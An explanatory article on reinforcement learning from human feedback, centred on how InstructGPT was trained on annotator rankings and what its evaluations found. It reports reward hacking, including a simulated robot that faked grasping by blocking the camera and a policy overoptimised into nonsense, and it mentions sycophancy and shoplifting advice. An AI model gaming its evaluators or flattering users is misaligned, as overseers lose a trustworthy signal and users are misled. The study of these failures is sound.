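# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: InstructGPT and the optimisation of annotator preferences

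## What it means to train a model on human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give the answers that people prefer. People compare answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to give answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI established the method for general assistants in 2022 with InstructGPT, a set of models built on its GPT-3 language model, and used it again for ChatGPT later that year. The people who compare the answers are a particular group following particular instructions, so the model could pick up their habits and blind spots along with their good judgement. Researchers still disagree about how much this happens, and how.

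### From predicting text to following instructions

An assistant of this kind starts as a base model, a language model trained only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge body of text, mostly from the web. A base model continues whatever text it gets. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with the governor of Florida, a deadline in an internet gambling law and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI had trained further to act as an assistant, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

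The base model and InstructGPT both had the answer, but they were trained on different objectives. An objective is the quantity that training pushes up. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, attributes base models' made-up facts and ignored instructions to the difference between predicting the next token on a web page and following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. For example, if questions about capital cities usually come in lists, a good prediction after "What is the capital of France?" is a question about Germany.

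The simplest fix is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers, still by predicting the next token. SFT trains the model to respond with an answer, and RLHF normally starts from a model trained this way. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes weaknesses of imitation when the task is writing summaries. The training objective doesn't distinguish a made-up fact from an odd choice of synonym, since both are departures from the example. It also trains the model to imitate every example, including the bad ones.

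It would be better to train a model on a stated goal, but for many requests nobody can state one. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who wants a funny reply, since there is no accepted formula for funny. The paper describes SFT as copying behaviour that people like, and RLHF as an attempt to infer the goal behind that behaviour. This attempt assumes that the goal can be expressed as a number for each answer, and that a neural network can learn to approximate that number.

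An annotator is a person paid or asked to judge model answers. A preference comparison records that an annotator chose one answer over another for the same prompt, the text that the model has to respond to. Lambert says one of the core reasons the method works is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. For example, people who can't define a good joke can still say which of two jokes is funnier. Comparisons also cause fewer problems than numerical ratings. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tried ratings from 1 to 10 and found that two good annotators would use the scale differently, and that scores drifted as the model changed.

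Annotators are too slow to judge every answer a language model produces in training. Ziegler and colleagues trained each model on two million answers, with at most 60,000 human judgements. Researchers therefore use those judgements to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Training adjusts the scores until the answers annotators chose tend to score higher than those they rejected. The language model is then trained by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The language model, now called the policy (a probability distribution over answers to a prompt), produces an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards answers that score well.

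### Robots, games and summaries

The modern form of the method comes from work on simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train behaviour that people can recognise but can't demonstrate, such as the movements of a robot with a body very unlike a human's. They showed annotators pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. On eight simulated robot tasks, the system performed nearly as well after 700 comparisons as ordinary reinforcement learning did with the true reward, which the system never received. Results were less consistent on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. In Qbert, the system never learned to clear the first level from human comparisons, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to watch.

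The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) adds that when they spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, the resulting flip was much less elegant.

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to text, using OpenAI's GPT-2 model. Training the model to continue a passage of fiction in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style took only 5,000 comparisons, in each of which an annotator chose among four continuations. Annotators preferred the trained model to the original 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. Summarisation went less well. After 60,000 comparisons, the models had become what the researchers called "smart copiers". They copied 71% of the sentences in their summaries of Reddit posts whole from the source, and 98% in their summaries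 of news articles. Annotators still preferred these summaries to ones written by people for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the articles. The researchers concluded that they and the annotators had been judging the summaries by different criteria.

Stiennon and colleagues tried again and supervised their annotators much more closely, giving them detailed instructions, answering questions in a shared chat room and sending regular feedback. They collected about 64,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. Annotators preferred the output of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to the human-written summary 61% of the time. For a model ten times that size, trained by imitation alone, the figure was 43%. To train InstructGPT, OpenAI then applied the same method to the broad mix of requests its customers were sending.

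Human comparisons have since become one training signal among several. Lambert, in the November 2026 edition of the textbook, calls RLHF "just one piece of post-training", the training that follows the base model. For mathematics and code, developers often use rewards that a program can check, such as a match with a known solution. Where no such check exists, *JudgmentBench* (2026) names two dominant signals, preference comparisons and rubrics. A rubric is a list of written criteria, often specific to one prompt ("includes exactly five distinct artifacts"), and an AI judge usually does the scoring. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, group rubrics with Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method in which a model compares answers against general written principles. These methods make the criteria explicit, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good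 Enough* (2026) points out that they depend heavily on the quality of the judge. According to Lambert, the balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, so it is hard for outsiders to tell how much of a current model's behaviour comes from human annotators.

### What the training optimises

RLHF trains a model to produce answers that get a high score from a reward model, and the score is a prediction of which answer an annotator would choose. Truth and the user's interests affect the score only to the extent that they influenced annotators' choices. In a 2017 OpenAI experiment, a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it, and the evaluators approved. The researchers fixed the problem without changing the algorithm, by adding lines to the picture that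 made depth easier to judge.

An annotator who can't check a medical claim will tend to choose the answer that looks right, and the recorded choice looks the same as an informed one. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives, and that every answer offered may be wrong. Ouyang and colleagues say that InstructGPT reflects the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their annotators and researchers, rather than any broader notion of human values.

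The reward model's predictions can also be wrong. It learns from a limited sample of answers, and a policy optimised hard enough against its score will eventually produce text unlike anything in that sample. RLHF therefore normally includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy without this penalty to maximise a positive-sentiment score, which in this test came from a classifier of product reviews, it wrote strings such as "flowed instantly easily easily easily". This is an extreme case of overoptimisation, which means raising a score past the point where the quality it stands for improves. The example matters for the question of bias because the strange text does not reflect human taste. Strange behaviour after preference training can come from flaws in the scoring model as well as from the annotators.

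### Bias, error and disagreement

Annotators' random errors affect a reward model differently from their biases. Christiano and colleagues allowed for such errors in their reward model by assuming that 10% of responses were random. Random responses move every result towards fifty-fifty, so detecting a difference takes more data, but they don't change which answer comes out ahead. If annotators choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, however, more comparisons from the same people will make the reward model's estimate of that bias more precise without removing it.

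Annotator bias is a systematic tendency to favour some feature of answers more than the stated criteria warrant. The feature might be length, a confident tone or agreement with the user. Agreeing with or flattering a user who needs correcting is called sycophancy. Bias can be hard to identify in practice because the criteria are often vague. Stiennon and colleagues found that about a third of their larger model's advantage over imitation came from differences in length. Whether this was bias depends on how much brevity a summary should give up for coverage, and they concede that the answer is partly arbitrary.

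Annotators can also disagree legitimately. The researchers in Ziegler and colleagues' project knew what they wanted and were trying to be consistent, yet when two of them picked the best of four texts, they agreed only about 60% of the time (chance would give 25%). If one summary is accurate but leaves something out, and another covers everything clumsily, two careful people can rank them differently without either being mistaken. A reward model that returns a single score can only represent a compromise between their preferences, and a small minority of annotators will have little influence on it. That may well be unfair to the minority, but it isn't annotator bias in the sense used here. Ouyang and colleagues left open how their models perform on requests where people disagree about the right behaviour.

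Agreement rates are a poor way to check for bias. In the later summary project, annotators agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, slightly more than researchers agreed with each other (73%). This is good evidence that the annotators were not careless, but the figure would be just as high if both groups overrated long summaries.

### How a bias could reach the model

For an annotator bias to end up in a trained model, three things have to happen:

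1. Annotators favour a feature beyond what the criteria warrant.
2. The reward model learns to give answers with that feature higher scores.
3. Optimisation against those scores makes the feature more common in the policy's answers.

Any of these can fail while the others hold, and different kinds of study test them.

Researchers can find out what annotators favour by checking which features of an answer predict the winner in a large set of recorded comparisons. This is difficult because the features are correlated. For example, a longer answer usually contains more information too. Experiments with annotators avoid this problem by changing one feature of an answer and keeping the rest fixed.

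A reward model can be tested the same way, by having it score the original and the edited answer. Its scores may not match the annotators' preferences. It may fail to learn a preference they had, or, if some feature happened to accompany good answers in the sample, it may learn a preference for that feature that the annotators never had.

Measuring the effect of optimisation on a feature requires a study that optimises against the reward and counts the feature before and after. Reward scores that favour the feature are not enough to show that optimisation will make it more common. If all of the policy's answers share the feature, for instance, optimisation cannot select for it. Mathematical analysis can help by working out when a bias in annotators' comparisons must grow. Studies of released models before and after preference training are closer to practice, but they have to rule out the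 base model's text and the SFT examples as the source of the feature. Evidence from deployed assistants is closer still, but even harder to attribute to one cause.

The 2019 summarisation experiments by Ziegler and colleagues show how difficult it is to trace a model's behaviour back through the reward model to annotators' preferences. Annotators preferred the first three sentences of the source, copied unchanged, to the human-written summary for 97% of Reddit posts and 89% of news articles. The model also copied more after training, with the share of news summaries that opened with the article's first three words rising from about 10% to 78%. But the researchers could only infer that the reward model had learned to reward copying.

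It is also unclear whether the annotators were biased. They were instructed to penalise inaccuracy, nothing in the instructions discouraged copying, and copied sentences are usually true. The researchers checked 30 news summaries from each model and found that 29 from the copying model were accurate, compared with 19 from the model trained by imitation. They suspected that some annotators were using copying as a quick test of accuracy, which would be a bias, but had no direct evidence. Stiennon and colleagues later found that annotators also preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written summary. They reviewed the cases by hand and generally agreed with the annotators.

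## How InstructGPT was trained

OpenAI trained InstructGPT in three stages, starting from GPT-3 models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. Annotators wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Annotators then ranked answers from the models, and the researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings. Finally, the researchers used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, to train the fine-tuned models to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

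According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), InstructGPT models became the default that January on its API, through which customers send requests to its models. OpenAI also used the name InstructGPT for models trained without reinforcement learning, such as text-davinci-002, which it trained to imitate highly rated answers. Ouyang and colleagues describe the full procedure, including reinforcement learning.

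### The annotators

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a company that supplies annotators. They kept the team small so that they could stay in close contact with people who were doing the work full time. Customers' prompts sometimes touched on controversial or upsetting subjects, so the researchers screened candidates in four ways:

1. Candidates flagged text that could provoke strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual, violent or political content. The researchers compared these flags with their own.
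2. Candidates ranked several answers to the same prompt by overall quality, and the researchers again checked for agreement with their own rankings.
3. Candidates wrote answers to a few sensitive prompts that needed careful handling. The researchers rated each answer from 1 to 7.
4. Candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire on demographic criteria, and it wanted a team that could cover many groups between them.

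The researchers aimed for 75% agreement on flagging and on rankings, and an average of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. These were soft cutoffs, and the final choice was subjective.

Candidates who ranked answers differently from the researchers were less likely to be hired as annotators, so any later agreement between the two groups' preferences would partly be a result of the hiring. The researchers continued to shape the annotators' judgements by training new annotators, writing detailed instructions for each task and answering questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room.

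Nineteen annotators, about half the team, answered a voluntary, anonymous demographic survey. About 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, or three to four people each. Roughly three quarters were under 35, nearly 90% had a university degree, and nobody was 65 or over. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?*, González Barman, Lohse and de Regt argue that a group like this lacks diversity, and that people's social positions affect what they notice and how they judge it. They also describe the group as almost half American, which doesn't match the survey.

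To save money, the researchers had only one annotator judge most comparisons, so it's impossible to tell whether a given choice reflects a view that most of the team shared, one person's taste or a mistake. Where the researchers could measure agreement, the annotators who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group, hired from the same suppliers without screening, agreed 77.3% of the time, so the screening doesn't seem to have produced an unusually uniform team.

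### What counted as a better answer

Annotators assessed each prompt and its answers in three steps, which González Barman, Lohse and de Regt reproduce from the instruction sheet. They first labelled the prompt itself, for example by noting whether the user's intent was unclear. They then gave each answer an overall rating from 1 to 7 and filled in a checklist covering problems such as made-up facts and harmful advice. Finally, they ranked all the answers from best to worst, with ties for answers of similar quality, and the reward model was trained on these rankings.

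Annotators judged whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. These criteria can conflict, and the researchers changed the order of priority during the project. Annotators put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when evaluating the finished models. Ouyang and colleagues say that truthfulness and harmlessness are what they really cared about, but that prioritising them in training would have required difficult decisions about when a model should refuse a request. They left those decisions to later work.

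This change makes it harder to identify annotator bias in the data. An annotator who ranked a very useful answer containing a small falsehood above a duller, accurate one could have been following the instructions for the training data. In the final evaluations, the same ranking would often be a mistake, although annotators could still prefer a much more helpful answer if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the subject was not a high-stakes one, such as medical or legal advice.

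The evaluation instructions also cover two of the biases that later researchers have studied most: favouring answers for their length alone, and favouring answers that go along with a user's mistake. Under helpfulness, they include not giving "overly long or rambling answers". Under truthfulness, they give the example of a user who asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, and require the answer to refute the premise. An annotator with either bias would have been departing from these criteria. However, the researchers told annotators to reward epistemic humility, meaning a willingness to admit uncertainty, so a preference for hedged answers in the data would partly reflect the researchers' own preference.

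The annotators had to guess a good deal when applying the criteria, because they had not written the customers' prompts and did not know where the answers would appear. They inferred what the user wanted and skipped prompts where the task was very unclear. Early in the project they also marked whether answers were "potentially harmful", but the researchers dropped this question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text.

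### Three sets of prompts

Most of the prompts came from customers using the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models, with an earlier InstructGPT model trained by imitation alone. OpenAI repeatedly notified these customers that their prompts could be used as training data. The researchers filtered out prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, kept at most about 200 per customer, and removed training prompts that contained personal information.

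The earlier model had also needed training prompts, but customers rarely sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3, so annotators wrote the first prompts themselves. Some were tasks they made up, some were instructions followed by several worked examples, and some were based on uses that people had described when applying for access to the API.

The researchers divided the prompts into a separate dataset for each stage. These are the training portions:

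| Stage | Prompts from annotators | Prompts from customers | Total | What annotators added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 | An example answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| PPO | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The SFT total overstates the number of separate tasks, because the researchers made several training examples from one instruction by changing its worked examples. The answers were short, averaging 38 tokens for the annotators' own prompts and 88 for customers' prompts.

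Annotators classified 45.6% of the API prompts in the reward model dataset as requests for a piece of writing, 12.4% as open questions and 11.2% as requests for ideas. Tasks like these rarely have one correct answer, so an annotator's judgement can depend heavily on taste. More than 96% of the whole dataset was in English. The customers who wrote the API prompts were not representative of the public, because OpenAI admitted them from a waiting list for most of the project, and the first people on that list were its own employees.

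### Imitating the annotators' answers

In supervised fine-tuning, the model receives a prompt and assigns a probability to each token of the annotator's answer, given the tokens before it. The loss for a token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the total loss.

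Ouyang and colleagues trained the SFT models on the example answers 16 times over. The models were already overfitting after the first pass, meaning that they had started to get worse at predicting answers outside the training set. But with further passes, the models' own answers scored higher with both the reward model and human raters, so the researchers chose the final SFT models by reward model score. Even the models trained purely by imitation were therefore selected partly for what annotators were predicted to like.

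The researchers did not start reinforcement learning from the exact SFT models that appear in the published comparisons. They trained separate starting models, using only two passes through the example answers and mixing in 10% ordinary text from GPT-3's original training data. If a published SFT model behaves differently from the finished InstructGPT, reinforcement learning may therefore not be the only reason.

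### Fitting a reward model to rankings

A reward model is a language model with a different last layer. GPT-3's last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The researchers replaced it with a layer that produces a single number, the score for the whole answer.

Rankings give an order but no scores, so the researchers needed an assumption to infer scores from them. They used the 1952 Bradley-Terry model, which Christiano and colleagues had already applied to video clips of simulated robots. It assumes that the log odds of an annotator choosing one answer over another equal the difference between the answers' scores. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo system in chess, which uses the difference between two players' ratings to estimate how likely one is to beat the other.

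Write r(x, A) for the score of answer A to prompt x. The predicted probability that an annotator chooses A over B is

P(A over B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

If the reward model gives the chosen answer a score of 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4, the difference of 0.8 corresponds to a predicted probability of 69% that the annotator prefers the first answer, and the loss is 0.37. If the annotator had chosen the lower-scoring answer, the loss would have been 1.17. Training raises the chosen answer's score relative to the other's. The size of this adjustment is proportional to one minus the predicted probability of the annotator's choice, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second.

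By the same arithmetic, annotators' biases affect the reward model's scores. If annotators choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, the loss across many such pairs is lowest when the longer answer scores log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41 points more. Adding those points is correct, because the reward model is trained to predict annotators' choices.

InstructGPT's loss does not allow for random errors, unlike the one Christiano and colleagues used. If an annotator mistakenly chooses the response that scores 5 points lower, that comparison has a loss of about 5, more than thirteen times that of the correct choice in the example above.

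Only differences between scores affect the loss, so adding the same amount to every score does not change it. The researchers shifted the scores so that the annotators' example answers averaged zero. The reward model predicts that annotators would prefer an answer scoring 1.0 to an answer scoring zero on the same prompt 73% of the time. Annotators never compared answers to different prompts, so the data do not determine how a good poem's score should compare with a good translation's.

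Annotators spend much of their time reading and understanding the prompt. Ziegler and colleagues had therefore shown their annotators four answers to each prompt, but asked them only to pick the best one. InstructGPT's annotators ranked between 4 and 9 answers. A ranking of K answers yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each prompt gave between 6 and 36 pairs. The 33,207 training prompts gave between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs in total, before the researchers dropped the ties.

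These pairs are not independent evidence. A ranking of 9 answers is one person's opinion about one prompt, and if that person likes bullet points, the preference can affect many of the 36 pairs. Ouyang and colleagues at first trained the reward model on all the pairs shuffled together. With 9 answers to a prompt, each answer took part in 8 separate updates, which caused the model to overfit within a single pass through the data.

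They solved this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch, which is the set of examples that contributes to one update. The loss for a prompt is then

loss = −(1 / number of pairs) × sum over pairs of log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

Dividing by the number of pairs stops a prompt with 9 answers from counting six times as much as a prompt with 4. The reward model also saves computation by scoring each answer once and reusing the score in every pair. With 64 prompts in a batch, a single update could use up to 2,304 comparisons. The researchers stopped after one pass through the data because further passes quickly led to overfitting.

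OpenAI trained one reward model with 6 billion parameters and used it for every size of policy. A 175-billion-parameter version could predict annotators' choices slightly better, but its training was less stable and using it would have required much more compute in the next stage. Sharing one reward model also makes the results easier to compare, because the 1.3-billion and 175-billion-parameter policies were both trained to maximise the same scores.

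### The objective for reinforcement learning

In the last stage, the policy answers customers' prompts, and the annotators add no new judgements. Training adjusts the policy to increase the following quantity:

average of [r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))] + γ × average of [log π(z)].

Here x is a customer's prompt, y is the policy's answer, r(x, y) is the reward model's score for the whole answer, and z is a piece of text from GPT-3's original training data. The policy gives y probability π(y|x), and the starting model gives it probability π₀(y|x).

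The KL penalty, β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)), discourages the policy from drifting away from the starting model. Averaged over the policy's answers, the log ratio is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02, so an answer with a reward of 1.0 and a log ratio of 20 has a penalised reward of 1.0 − 0.02 × 20 = 0.6.

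A log ratio of 20 means that the whole answer has become almost 500 million times more probable, but over 100 tokens that is an average increase of only about 22% per token. At this setting, a log ratio of 50 cancels one point of reward. An answer with a lower reward of 0.8 and a log ratio of 5 would therefore end up with 0.7, a higher score than the first answer.

Stiennon and colleagues note that the penalty also discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer. Staying close to the starting model mattered for InstructGPT because most of the ranked answers came from SFT models and only some from policies already trained with PPO. The researchers could in principle repeat the cycle by collecting new rankings of the latest policy's answers and training a new reward model on them.

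The penalty depends on how much the probability of an answer has changed, whatever the reason annotators liked it, so it does not filter out annotator bias. A shift towards flattering answers is penalised as much as a shift towards accurate ones if the probabilities change equally. The size of β controls how far the policy can move towards either. When people rated models trained with different values of β, both no penalty and a β of 2 gave poor results, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02.

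The remaining term, γ × average of log π(z), rewards the policy for still predicting ordinary text well. The researchers added it because PPO on customers' prompts had made the models worse at some standard language tests. Strengthening the KL penalty instead did not restore performance on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, even with a β of 2, a hundred times the usual value. A γ of 27.8 worked reasonably well at all three model sizes.

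This term defines the variant called PPO-ptx, where "ptx" refers to the mix of pretraining text. Ouyang and colleagues call the version with γ set to zero "PPO". "InstructGPT" means PPO-ptx unless they state otherwise.

### How PPO changes the policy

Training used PPO to increase the objective. In each round, the policy generated answers to a batch of 512 prompts. The reward model scored them, and the training program subtracted the KL penalty token by token. Another network, the value function, estimated how much reward to expect. It had 6 billion parameters and started as a copy of the reward model.

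An answer's advantage is the reward it earned minus the reward expected. If the value function had predicted 0.2 for the answer with a penalised reward of 0.6, the advantage would be roughly 0.4, and PPO would make the answer's tokens more probable. If it had predicted 0.9, the advantage would be negative, and PPO would make the same tokens less probable. (In practice the program estimates an advantage for each token.) An answer therefore has to do better than the policy's usual attempts at that prompt, so optimisation cannot select for a feature that every attempt shares.

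Stiennon and colleagues had kept the value function separate from the policy. In earlier designs the two shared parameters, so updates to the value function early in training could damage the policy's ability to generate text.

Advantages come from a limited sample of answers and from imperfect predictions, so it is risky to change the policy a lot on the strength of one batch. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, dealt with this by clipping. Let ρ be the probability of a token under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the answer, and let A be its advantage. PPO increases the average of

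min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A),

where "clip" replaces any value outside the range with the nearest end of the range. InstructGPT used ε = 0.2. If a token had a probability of 10% and a positive advantage, PPO has a reason to raise it to 12% but no reason to raise it further in that round. If the advantage was negative, the incentive to lower it runs out at 8%. Taking the smaller of the two values means that clipping never hides a change that makes things worse. If the token with a positive advantage has somehow fallen to 5%, the formula still counts the full loss and pushes the probability back up.

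*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as a way to approximate an explicit limit on the size of each update, with less computation than earlier algorithms needed to enforce one. The original evidence for clipping came from Schulman and colleagues, who trained small networks to control simulated robots on seven movement tasks. They scaled the results so that random behaviour scored 0 and the best run on each task scored 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. Without clipping or any other restraint, the average was −0.39, because training on one task left the robot performing far worse than random.

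Clipping and the KL penalty both restrain change in the policy. Clipping keeps each step small by comparing the policy with its version from the start of the round, but hundreds of small steps in one direction can still add up to a large change. The KL penalty limits the total change because it always compares the policy with the starting model. Its coefficient, β, therefore matters more than clipping in determining how strongly InstructGPT was optimised towards annotators' preferences.

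Ouyang and colleagues ran this process for roughly 500 rounds, producing about 256,000 answers, or about eight to each of the 31,000 prompts. The program split each batch of answers into eight parts, made one update with each part and then discarded the batch. Longer training did not help the 1.3-billion-parameter model.

Annotators took no part in these rounds, but their judgements influenced the researchers' choice of settings. The researchers chose the batch size by human evaluation, and they tried a range of learning rates (how far the parameters move in each update) and kept the models that people rated most highly. Annotators' preferences could therefore affect InstructGPT through the example answers they wrote and the choice between finished models, as well as through the reward model. A bias in InstructGPT could have come from any of these sources.

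### The cost in computing

Ouyang and colleagues measure computing in petaflop/s-days, each the work of a machine that performs a thousand trillion operations a second for a whole day. Pretraining the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Supervised fine-tuning of the same model took 4.9 (0.13% as much), and PPO-ptx took 60 (1.6%). The researchers give no separate figure for the reward model, which was far smaller and needed only one pass through its data. PPO-ptx took twice as long to train as PPO alone because they used eight examples of ordinary pretraining text for every answer the policy wrote.

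## What the InstructGPT experiments found

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues reported that annotators preferred answers from the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to answers from the largest GPT-3, which has more than 100 times as many. The training optimises for this kind of approval. The models improved less on tests of truthfulness, toxic text, stereotypes and the skills that GPT-3 already had, and on some of these tests they did not improve at all.

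### What annotators preferred

The test prompts came from customers who had not contributed to the training data. For each prompt, annotators compared a model's answer with one from the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, which the researchers chose as a common baseline because its performance was near the middle of the range. For the main results, the annotators who had produced the training data made these comparisons.

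Annotators most preferred the outputs of the models trained with PPO, followed by those of the SFT models, then GPT-3 with a prefix of worked examples that put it into an instruction-following mode, and finally plain GPT-3. Adding ordinary text to the training, as PPO-ptx does, made little difference to their preferences. They preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had the prefix.

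In direct comparisons of the largest models, annotators preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time (±3 percentage points) and to GPT-3 with the prefix 71% of the time (±4).

The 85% figure is high partly because plain GPT-3 often doesn't attempt the task. In an example from OpenAI's announcement, the prompt asks for an explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old. GPT-3 produced more requests of the same kind, such as one to explain the theory of gravity. InstructGPT produced a sentence about people going to the moon and taking pictures, which people would prefer whatever their taste in answers.

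The 71% figure is more informative because the prefix makes GPT-3 a stronger baseline. Two of the researchers competed to write the prefix, spending an hour each, and the winning entry was the one that gave GPT-3 the highest reward model score.

The prompts could also have favoured InstructGPT, since customers had written them for an earlier InstructGPT model. The researchers therefore repeated the test with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The results were much the same, although the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse.

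InstructGPT's 73.4% win rate against the SFT model is the best measure of the effect of preference training, because neither comparison with GPT-3 separates that effect from the effect of imitation. The measure is still imperfect, because reinforcement learning started from a model trained differently from the SFT model in the comparison.

The researchers also compared InstructGPT with models trained on FLAN and T0, two academic collections of existing language tasks, such as classification and question answering, with instructions added. They fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 on about a million examples from each. Annotators preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that academic datasets favour tasks that a program can score. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while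 open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

The checklist that annotators filled in for each answer gives some idea of what they were responding to. InstructGPT attempted the right task more often than GPT-3 and kept better to explicit limits, such as a maximum of two paragraphs. The second result is useful evidence of a real improvement, because the number of paragraphs isn't a matter of taste. Annotators judged InstructGPT's language suitable for a customer assistant in 90% of cases, compared with 81% for GPT-3.

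### Invented details and common myths

Some tasks, such as summarising an article, are "closed-domain", which means the answer should use only information from the prompt. On these tasks, annotators found invented information in 41% of GPT-3's answers and 21% of InstructGPT's.

OpenAI's announcement gives a slightly lower rate for InstructGPT, 17%, and reports 8% for the SFT models. So the models trained on preferences made up information less often than GPT-3, but about twice as often as the models trained by imitation alone.

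The researchers don't explain this difference. The SFT answers may simply have been shorter, which would leave less room for invention. Annotators, who had instructions to put helpfulness first when ranking answers for training, may also have rewarded useful-looking details that weren't in the source. One of the printed examples shows how this could happen. The prompt asks for a shopping list based on a recipe that gives almost no quantities. The annotator's own answer is a bare list of ingredients, while InstructGPT's includes eight zucchini, a pound of beef and a quarter of a cup of ketchup. A shopper might well prefer the list with quantities, even though the model made most of them up. Nobody tested whether annotators ranked such answers higher.

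The researchers measured truthfulness about the world with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 short questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. An answer such as "I have no comment" can be true but not informative, so the test also counts answers that are both.

Automatic and human scoring of the answers gave quite different results. Language models trained to mark the answers classified 25% of the largest GPT-3's as true and informative, compared with 69% of the largest InstructGPT's. Human markers found improvements that Ouyang and colleagues call "small but significant". The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT was an exception, scoring slightly worse with human markers than a GPT-3 of the same size. Its score from the automatic marking was higher than that GPT-3's, at 29% to 19%.

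Ouyang and colleagues thank Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, two of TruthfulQA's creators, for pointing out that the automatic scores overstated the gains. In the first version of the InstructGPT paper, they wrote that InstructGPT gave true and informative answers "about twice as often" as GPT-3. In the NeurIPS version later that year, they wrote only "more often".

TruthfulQA includes some questions chosen because GPT-3 got them wrong, which puts GPT-3 at a disadvantage. But on the remaining questions, InstructGPT's advantage was only a couple of percentage points smaller.

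The researchers also tried instructing the models to reply "I have no comment" when they were not certain of the answer. The PPO models then tended to give true but uninformative answers, while GPT-3 was more likely to state falsehoods confidently. Automatic scoring rated 93% of one 6-billion-parameter PPO model's answers as true, but only 19% as both true and informative. A model can therefore get a high truth score by declining to answer, so the score alone is little evidence of whether the model is useful.

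### Toxic text and stereotypes

To measure toxicity, the researchers gave the models the beginnings of sentences from a dataset called RealToxicityPrompts and scored the continuations with Perspective, an automatic toxicity detector. They deliberately included many toxic beginnings, so the scores are higher than they would be in ordinary use. These are the average scores for the largest models:

| Instruction to the model | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT |
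|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be polite, respectful and unbiased | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Be as biased and offensive as possible | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 only when the prompt asked for respectful output, and it was much more toxic when the prompt asked for offensive output. Human raters judged continuations of 1,729 of the text beginnings, and their ratings confirmed the results for the respectful instruction and for no instruction. The researchers report that InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when given the respectful instruction.

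This looks like a gain in following instructions, including requests for less toxic output. It also fits the order of priorities in the training data. For example, when a prompt asked how to steal from a grocery store, GPT-3 produced a list of unrelated questions and InstructGPT produced a paragraph of advice. Ouyang and colleagues attribute that answer to their decision to put helpfulness first. Annotators who ranked such answers highly were following their instructions, so this would not count as annotator bias.

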